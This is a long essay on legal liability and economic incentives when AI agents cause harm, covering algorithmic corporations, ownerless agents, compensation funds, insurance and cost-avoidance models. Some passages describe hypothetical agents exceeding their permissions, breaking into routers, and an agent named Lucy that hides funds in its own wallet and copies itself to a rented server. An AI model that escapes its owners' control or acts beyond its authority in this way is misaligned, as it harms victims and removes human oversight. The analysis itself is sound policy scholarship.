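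Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to holding each principal responsible for its own agent. He works from Promise Theory, a way of modelling systems whose parts make their own choices. Its "Downstream Principle" puts responsibility on whoever receives something and decides to act on it. An agent doesn't have to follow a terrible recommendation from the language model it calls, and the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent. On this view, the householder's assistant should have checked MeshBoost's advice before using it.

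This is a good way to assess fault among businesses that can refuse each other's work, but it is less helpful to a stranger who never had that choice. Burgess also gives the end user final responsibility for using the chain, and expects tracing to often end in a compromise between several parties instead of a single culprit. The defence contractor would have to do that tracing before it knew whom to sue.

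American courts have sometimes moved this burden to the defendants. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove who had fired it, so California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the same court let him call on all the doctors and nurses who had looked after him to explain the injury. The agents' case is closer to *Ybarra*, because the people who had control also had the information. In *Summers*, both hunters had been careless, but a claimant may be unable to show that E or F was careless.

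For businesses, joint liability with a way out seems the best of the three. D could sue F, and F could escape by naming E and producing a record that the figure in the request was already 40 when it arrived. E could do the same with B. A business without such a record would bear the loss, which is fair because it could have kept one. The rule would be much too harsh on the householder, who couldn't have recorded what MeshBoost told another company's agent. He should have to hand over any records he has, and pay only if he was careless. Ana can still be the buyer under contract law and have a claim against B.

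### A company run by AI

Arbel and colleagues would replace the chain with a single legal entity. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. For the home network, it would work roughly like this:

1. The householder registers the company. The register records him as its owner, along with a company number and a public key.
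2. He gives the matching private key to an AI manager, such as his assistant.
3. The manager issues limited permissions to other agents. One copy may inspect the network settings, another may spend up to $100, and an outside model may only read and advise.
4. When an agent tries to buy something, the seller checks its permission against the register. A purchase over the limit fails.
5. If the check succeeds, the purchase is the company's. The company can't argue that the agent exceeded its authority, as it sometimes could with an employee, because the law doesn't recognise the agent separately.
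6. If the company causes harm, the victim sues it. The owner ordinarily loses only what he has put in.

The register names the owner, so it provides thin identity, the link between an action and a human. Arbel and colleagues also want thick identity, telling agents apart by their goals, so that the law can put pressure on the AI itself. They argue that if a Walmart employee murders people, it would be perverse to punish only Walmart, since the employee could have prevented the murders most easily. Similarly, a person who delegates a thousand small decisions can't check them all.

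Penalties have to reach the right agent to have any effect. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. With AI, it isn't clear whether an assistant and its 17 copies are one agent or 18.

The company is meant to make that question unnecessary. Whatever its goals, an agent needs money and computing power, and a court can take both from the company. An AI manager would therefore have a reason to share the key only with agents whose goals matched its own. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear.

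That part of the argument is mostly theory, and it works only if the AI has a goal that the company's money will serve later. An agent that a fraudster sets up for one afternoon loses nothing when its company goes bankrupt the next day. Arbel and colleagues also concede that an owner could take all the money out and close the company, leaving little for the AI to protect or for victims to claim. The register of owners is more promising, and it doesn't depend on how AI systems respond to fines.

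### Actions without a certificate

Under the proposal, an action legally counts as a company's only if it carries the company's certificate. This works for purchases, because a seller can refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't present one. But it works badly for break-ins, because a router with a default password doesn't check for certificates, and an agent that exceeds its permissions has no reason to present one. Read strictly, the rule would make the company responsible for the authorised purchases but nobody responsible for the intrusion.

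Arbel and colleagues do allow other claims, such as one against a person who negligently created a harmful system. But a presumption would fill the gap more directly. If an agent was running on the company's servers or spending its money, a court could presume that its uncertified actions were the company's too. The company could rebut this by showing that an intruder had taken over the server.

Owners could also set up companies with almost no assets. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, partly because it would encourage people to register, and say they would reconsider if it worked badly. They rely on courts to "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital, mixes its money with the owner's, or hides a fraud. Courts don't always do so. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi ran over a pedestrian. Its owner had allegedly divided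 his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to make him pay personally, and that raising the minimum was up to the legislature.

Dividing a fleet of agents among separate companies would be easier than dividing a fleet of taxis. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage this, which would work only if the cost were more than trivial. Requiring a minimum amount of capital or insurance would protect victims better than years of litigation over the corporate veil, but it would also make registration less attractive to someone like the householder.

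Many agents would never register voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by a vehicle that an unregistered agent controls can't refuse to deal with that agent, and some sellers would rather not know who is buying. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require agents that take economically significant actions to register, and businesses to check that they have. A business that didn't check could become jointly liable, and banks would turn unregistered agents away. Arbel and colleagues see a precedent in Wyoming and Tennessee, which already recognise organisations that members govern partly through software.

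Credential checks by sellers and banks would miss an agent like MJ Rathbun, which offered free code and wrote a blog, and so dealt with neither. Shambaugh wants platforms to enforce rules on identification and ownership, which would mean GitHub asking for a credential before an agent could post. MJ Rathbun's operator, who wanted to stay anonymous, would then have had to give a name or pass the agent off as a person. The rule would also make speech conditional on an identity check.

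### Electronic persons and arrested ships

The European Parliament raised a simpler idea in a resolution of February 2017. It asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. A victim would then always have a defendant, but the resolution didn't settle where the defendant would get its money. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. An A-corp partly meets the objection, since it has a human owner and could be required to hold capital.

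Legal personality looks more useful when no owner is left. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines an agent called Lucy that has moved money into a cryptocurrency wallet only it controls and copied itself to a rented server. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, says nobody has documented such a system but existing technology would allow it. On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill to make the companies behind AI agents liable when the agents hack into other people's systems. The bill would do nothing about Lucy if no company were behind the agent.

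*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares ownerless agents to ships. A ship can cause enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. A court can have the ship arrested in port and, if the owner doesn't come forward and pay, sell it or its cargo. The paper suggests that a court could likewise seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software.

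The comparison with ships fits the agent's funds better than its software. A ship is worth a lot of money and can't be copied, so its owner usually provides security to get it back, but someone who loses an agent can start another copy in minutes. Lucy's wallet would be worth seizing, but a court may be unable to open it without the key. An order to the company that rents out the server could stop the agent, though this would do more to prevent further harm than to help people already harmed.

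Before a court treats an agent as ownerless, it should look for the last person who ran it. That person could still be presumed responsible until they proved they had shut the agent down or handed it to someone else. This would discourage people from abandoning agents. It wouldn't help in an example that Leibo and colleagues give, in which an agent earns enough to pay for its own server and causes harm years after its owner has died, because by then the heirs may have spent the estate.

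### Compensation funds

The Parliament's 2017 resolution also mentioned compensation funds, which don't need a defendant. Drivers in Britain already pay for something similar through their insurers, which finance the Motor Insurers' Bureau. The Bureau compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers. EU countries must have equivalent bodies.

A fund for untraced agents would have more trouble with fraud than the motor funds do. European law lets the motor funds refuse most claims for property damage by unidentified vehicles, because people could damage their own cars and blame a stranger. Injuries are harder to fake, but agents mostly cause losses of money, data or reputation. D, for example, could blame an unknown agent for its own mistake in ordering stock. The fund would have to require server logs and a prompt police report, and perhaps pay only for costs it could check, such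 as restoring a damaged system. Shambaugh could have documented the attack very well, but the fund would have struggled to put a price on the harm.

A compensation fund also needs contributors. Motor insurers can pass the cost on to drivers because car insurance is compulsory, but there is no compulsory insurance for agents. A levy on commercial models would be easy to collect, but it would charge B's customers for harm done by people who run open-weight models at home and pay nothing.

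If the fund took over the victim's claim after paying, it could pursue any operator who was later identified. It would also be better than a single victim at identifying operators, because it might notice that 30 of its several hundred files involved the same server or email address. It could then afford lawyers to ask a court to have the owner identified.

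## The incentives each default creates

A compensation fund pays victims, but it gives a careless deployer no reason to become more careful unless the deployer's contribution depends on its record. A presumption of responsibility can prevent some harm, because whoever expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. How well this works depends on what prevention costs each party, and on whether claimants can find the party presumed responsible and that party can pay.

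### The cheapest way to prevent a loss

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One method is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, the party that could have prevented the loss for the least money. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue suggests that when financial or legal AI gives negligent advice, this party may be the developer or the adviser.

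Suppose an agent causes a $10,000 loss in 2% of its tasks, an expected loss of $200 per task. Firm B, the deployer, can spend $50 per task on checks that cut the risk by 75%. Firm C, the developer, can spend $1 per task on improving its model, which cuts the risk by 40%. Ana, the user, can watch the agent work, which cuts the risk by 50% but takes $120 worth of her time per task. These figures are invented and assume the precautions work independently.

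| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| User | $120 | $100 | $220 |
| Developer | $1 | $120 | $121 |
| Deployer | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| Deployer and developer | $51 | $30 | $81 |
| All three | $171 | $15 | $186 |

The lowest possible total is $81. If Ana has to pay for losses and can't make a deal with anyone, she takes no care, because care would cost her $120 and save only $100, so the total stays at $200. If C has to pay, it improves the model and the total falls to $121. If B has to pay, it runs the checks and the total falls to $100, but nobody makes the $1 improvement that would save another $20.

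A deployer default is therefore the best of the three with these figures. But if B's checks cost $160, B wouldn't run them to save $150, and a developer default would be better.

Shop D might also be able to prevent some losses with little effort, such as by emailing Ana to confirm an order for 40 chairs. But D has little reason to do this if somebody else always pays. A court could reduce D's claim if D skipped an obvious check.

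### Bargaining over who takes care

Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) explains why the default might not matter. If people could bargain without cost, they would agree on the cheapest arrangement regardless of who bore the loss by default. Ana would gain by paying B anything up to $150 for checks that cost B $50, and it would be worth paying C for its improvement too. The total would be $81 under every default, although different people would bear it.

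Coase didn't think bargaining was free in practice. Ana usually has to accept B's standard terms, and a stranger can't negotiate with an agent's owner before a break-in. B and C do negotiate, or at least agree on a price, so his argument is most relevant to them.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing businesses. If the law only divides existing liability between the developer and the businesses, neither their care nor their profits change, because the developer raises its fee to cover its share. New liability can increase care if care would prevent most of the losses, but it can reduce care if most losses are unavoidable, because it makes the whole business less profitable. The model covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes, and assumes that the developer and each business can agree on safety as well as price when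 they share liability.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) gets a different result by assuming that buyers can't see how much a developer has spent on accuracy. In its model, an AI advises a professional, such as a doctor, on whether to take a risky action. The professional can pay to check the advice, but checking doesn't catch every error.

If the professional is liable, he checks when it is worth the effort, but the developer spends nothing on accuracy because it can't charge more for an improvement that nobody can see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the professional often checks too little. A professional worried about his reputation may instead become too cautious, because he knows he won't bother to check and fears the blame for a mistake.

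De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the professional liable can be better only when it leads to worthwhile checking. Once the AI is accurate enough for checking to be unnecessary, making the developer liable is better, so the best default may change as models improve. Better checking may also lead the developer to improve the model less. If the professional catches 80% of errors, the developer avoids 80% less liability from each improvement in accuracy.

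The disagreement between the models matters for B and C. If B can verify that C has made the $1 improvement, it can pay C to make it. If B can't verify the improvement, a deployer default may leave the total at $100. Requiring C to publish reliable error rates would make a deployer default work better, because B could then choose a safer AI model.

Contracts can also weaken incentives. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, states in a model bill that developers of the most advanced AI routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses with little ability to test it. In Tsoy's model, a lower price would compensate those businesses for taking on the liability. But if buyers can't see the quality of the AI, passing liability to them removes C's reason to improve it.

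*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a third model, in which weak safety rules that apply only to downstream businesses can make AI less safe. The developer of the general-purpose model does less about safety because it knows those businesses must meet the minimum anyway. Tsoy doesn't find this effect, and attributes the difference partly to the third model's simpler costs and lack of competition. Both results concern safety standards, so they don't show that a presumption would backfire, but they do suggest caution about combining a small penalty for B with no penalty for C.

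### Dividing the loss

B and C can reach $81 without a bargain if each bears enough of the loss. Once C has improved its model, B's $50 checks save $90, so they are worthwhile to B if it bears at least 56% of each loss. Once B runs the checks, C's $1 improvement saves $20, so C needs to bear only 5%. Any split that leaves B with 56% to 95% of each loss works.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a party with no exposure to liability will invest too little in prevention. In its example, a person who approves an agent's last step can be liable for the outcome, while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Colorado's 2026 AI law divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault in some discrimination cases.

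If B and C each owe only a share of the loss, the victim can be left short when C is abroad or insolvent. Recourse avoids this because B pays the victim in full and then seeks to recover the money from C. In the example, C will improve its model if B can recover the full loss from C in more than 5% of cases. But if B can recover it in more than about 44% of cases, B's checks cost B more than they save. B should therefore recover only if it shows that the model was at fault.

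Herbosch would make the deployer's duty of care stricter the more the developer tells the deployer about the system's limits. This gives the developer a reason to share what it knows. It could also encourage the developer to send the deployer 200 pages of warnings, so only information that the deployer could realistically act on should make the duty stricter.

### Deployers with little to lose

Alan Sykes's *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984) examines when holding an employer liable for an employee's wrongs makes a difference. If the employee can pay, the two can divide the risk by contract. If he can't, he has less reason to be careful, and making the employer liable gives it a reason to supervise him. A software agent is the extreme case because it has no assets, but some deployers have very few themselves.

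Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause tend to take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. Suppose B has only $2,000. Without checks, it has a 2% chance of losing that money, an expected cost of $40. With checks, it spends $50 and still has a 0.5% chance of losing the $2,000, an expected cost of $60, so it will skip the checks.

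B would need more than about $3,333 for the checks to be worthwhile on a single task. A business that runs 1,000 tasks without checks can expect 20 losses totaling $200,000, so it would need much more money for the threat of liability to have its full effect.

A deployer that can hide has less incentive to run checks, just as one with few assets does. Let *p* be the chance that a victim traces the agent to B and wins. Without checks, B expects to pay 200*p* dollars. With them, it expects to pay 50 + 50*p*. The checks are worthwhile only if *p* is more than one third. If B also has only *A* dollars in assets, up to the full $10,000, then *p* × *A* must be more than about 3,333. A deployer with $5,000 will run the checks only if it expects victims to succeed more than two times in three.

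A presumption can determine whether B runs checks. In the earlier calculation about 1,000 disputed actions, claimants who had to prove who was responsible succeeded in 30% of valid cases. At that rate, B expects to pay $60 without checks and $65 with them, so it skips them. If a presumption raises the success rate to 90%, B expects to pay $180 without checks and $95 with them. B then has a strong reason to run them, provided that victims can prove the basic fact.

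The developer's decision is much less sensitive to the chance of having to pay, because its improvement is so cheap that it is worth making even if C has to pay in only one case in 50. This supports using C as a backstop when B is too poor to pay or can't be found. De Chiara and colleagues describe an earlier model by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier (2005), in which making only the user of a product liable works well if users can pay and can see how safe the product is. If users can't pay in full, making the manufacturer cover the shortfall may be desirable. For agents, C would pay only what the victim couldn't collect from B.

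Courts could also respond to hiding by raising damages. If victims trace one agent in four, multiplying damages by four would make the deployer's expected cost match the harm. But this doesn't work on a deployer that can't pay even the original amount. Higher damages are more promising as a way to limit autonomy. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) finds that when an AI product could cause a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, charging companies more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can discourage them from making the product too autonomous.

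### How people would respond

Presuming the user responsible could discourage worthwhile uses of agents. Suppose a task is worth $150 to Ana and could be done at a total cost of $81, including expected losses. If she faces an expected loss of $200 and understands the risk, she won't use the agent. If she doesn't understand it, she uses the agent and may get a bill for $10,000. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the related problem that people may give instructions as general as "go make $1 million" without any reliable way to control what the agent then does.

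A deployer default encourages monitoring only if B can't avoid liability by failing to monitor the agent. Blycha and colleagues point out that when a principal's liability depends on how much control it exercises, an operator could avoid liability by failing to control its agent. A presumption based on B's key or account works better because it applies whether or not B monitors the agent.

The default also changes what B gains from keeping logs. If claimants have to prove everything, the logs may mostly help claimants, so B has a reason to delete the logs. If B has to disprove responsibility, it needs the logs, but it may design them to protect itself. Alex Chan's *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (2026) studies "algorithmic defensive design", in which developers shape the record their later liability depends on. B could record every time Ana taps "OK" but leave out the agent's note that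 40 looked wrong. A law that relies on logs should therefore specify what they must contain.

Deployers might also move their agents into companies with few assets. A well-funded deployer could cut its expected cost for a single task from $100 to $40 by setting up a company with $2,000 in it. There is some evidence that businesses do this. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. They inferred the motive from the growth of small companies in hazardous industries, so other causes may explain part of that growth.

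Competition can give an AI agent's owner more reason to stay anonymous. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated tax-filing service whose owner is unknown. The service pays no tax, so it can undercut services with known owners. Avoiding liability would give it a further advantage. Fagan proposes bounties for people who take control of ownerless agents. Few people would want the bounty unless they were protected from claims over what the agent did before they took control.

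A developer default would give C a reason to watch its customers more closely and turn away those it couldn't check. Some of this would be useful, but C might also refuse small businesses whose agents were safe, because checking them would cost more than the businesses paid in fees.

### Would a lighter rule bring agents into the open?

A legislature could reduce the liability of deployers that identify their agents, but the reduction would be worth least to the deployers it is most important to attract.

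Suppose victims can trace a deployer only 20% of the time. The deployer runs no checks and expects to pay $40 per task. If it identified its agent so that victims could always trace it, its cost would rise to $100. The law could keep that cost at $40 only by letting the deployer pay just a fifth of each loss. Checks still wouldn't be worthwhile at that level, so the deployer would identify itself and remain careless.

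The law could instead remove all liability for identified deployers that run the checks. A deployer would then pay $50 per task, still $10 more than by hiding. Identification would need to bring another benefit worth at least $10 per task, such as access to shops that refuse anonymous agents.

A deployer that victims can already trace 90% of the time expects to pay $95, so it would identify itself in return for a small discount. A lighter rule would therefore mostly attract deployers that victims would have found anyway. Blycha and colleagues argue that harm would fall in proportion to the share of agents that people register, but this is true only if the registered agents are as dangerous as the rest.

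They also suggest requiring registration for any significant economic activity, much as Arbel and colleagues do. That would work better on shopping agents than a discount, but it would do little about break-ins. The tracing methods in *Who Owns This Agent?* have a similar limit. Planting distinctive words for an agent to pick up gives an exact match when its operator isn't trying to avoid detection.

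A lighter burden of proof would be a more sensible reward than a discount. An identified deployer might only have to produce evidence that a thief used its key, while one that disguised its agent would have to persuade the court. Identified deployers would benefit in close cases but would still pay in full if the court found them responsible.

### What insurance adds

Insurance can give a deployer a reason to take care before anything goes wrong. Ignoring overheads, an insurer would charge B $200 per task without checks and $50 with them. If the insurer can see that B runs the checks, B saves $150 in premiums by spending $50 on checks. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and B has no reason to run the checks.

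The deployer with $2,000 wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because the premium and checks would cost $100 and it expects to lose only $40 by going without. A legislature would have to require insurance or a deposit. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to insure themselves or post a bond before getting their agents certified.

One of Verisk's optional exclusions of January 2026 removes general liability cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Another removes only the cover for defamation and similar harms. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for several kinds of professional and management policies, which applies to almost any use of AI.

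Even without an exclusion, a general liability policy usually wouldn't cover a purely financial loss such as the cost of 36 unwanted chairs. B would need professional or technology liability insurance, and would have to check whether that policy covered decisions nobody at B had made.

Some insurers do offer cover for AI. In 2025, Armilla began selling a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers claims when an AI system performs worse than expected. In the example, this might help if the error rate rose from 2% to 5%, but it would not cover the 2% that B expected from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests agents against its own safety standard and arranges cover for those that pass. This is closer to what the theory recommends, because the insurer can see some of the precautions before setting a price.

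Liability rules also affect insurers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that insurers can influence AI developers mainly over harms the developers are liable for, and argues that no-fault liability generally helps insurers act as regulators. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability can leave the people it protects worse off if it raises the cost of insuring them by more than the added safety is worth. In the chairs example, Ana would pay for B's insurance through a higher fee.

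### Disputed cash withdrawals

Disputes over cash machine withdrawals provide some evidence about what happens when the law changes who bears a disputed loss. In 1980 Dorothy Judd, a Citibank customer in New York, denied making two withdrawals totalling $800. She had evidence that she was at work at the time, but Citibank had computer printouts showing that someone had used her card and the correct code. The judge in *Judd v. Citibank* believed her and refused to give the printouts so much weight that no honest customer could rebut them.

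Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) and *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) compare American and British banks. American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong. British banks could tell customers that their systems were secure and leave them to prove otherwise, which was almost impossible. According to Anderson, this made British banks careless, and they suffered more fraud. American banks spent less money on security but used it more effectively.

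The comparison fits the theory well. Customers couldn't inspect or improve a bank's computers, so making them bear the loss prevented very little fraud. Ana can't inspect or improve B's servers either, so making her bear the loss would also do very little to prevent it.

But the comparison between the two countries wasn't a controlled experiment. Their banks used different systems and faced different criminals, and British banks had a reason to record some thefts as customers' mistakes. Banks also controlled most of the system they were defending, while B relies on C for the model. Anderson's evidence supports putting the burden on a business instead of its customers, but it doesn't establish how B and C should divide that burden.

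### Britain's reimbursement rule

Britain has more recently tested a rule that combines payment to the victim with recourse. Since 7 October 2024, payment companies have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending them money by domestic bank transfer. The customer's bank pays, up to £85,000, and recovers half from the bank that received the money. It can deduct up to £100 from the refund, and can refuse to pay if the customer took part in the fraud. It can also refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable to the fraud.

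The rule gives both banks a reason to act. The sending bank can question an unusual payment, and the receiving bank can look for accounts that criminals use to collect money. The victim doesn't have to work out which bank made the bigger mistake.

Victims have recovered more of their money. The Payment Systems Regulator reported that in the rule's first three months, companies returned £27 million, or 86% of the money lost in the cases it covered. In 2023, when reimbursement was largely voluntary, the largest banking groups returned 67%. The two figures cover slightly different groups of payments and companies, but the share returned clearly rose.

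It is less clear that the rule has reduced fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted losses of about £460 million from this kind of fraud in 2023 and £451 million in 2024. Cases fell by about a fifth in 2024, but the rule applied for less than three months of that year. In the first half of 2025, losses were 12% higher than a year earlier. They might have risen further without the rule, but its effect is hard to isolate because criminals were changing their methods and banks were introducing other protections at the same time.

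The fraud also differs from an agent's mistake because a stranger deceives the customer into making the payment. That is closer to a web page hijacking B's agent than to the agent misreading 4 as 40. The banks are also licensed, easy to identify and nearly always able to pay. The British figures therefore can't show how a deployer would behave if it had $2,000 in the bank and a two-in-three chance of not being found.
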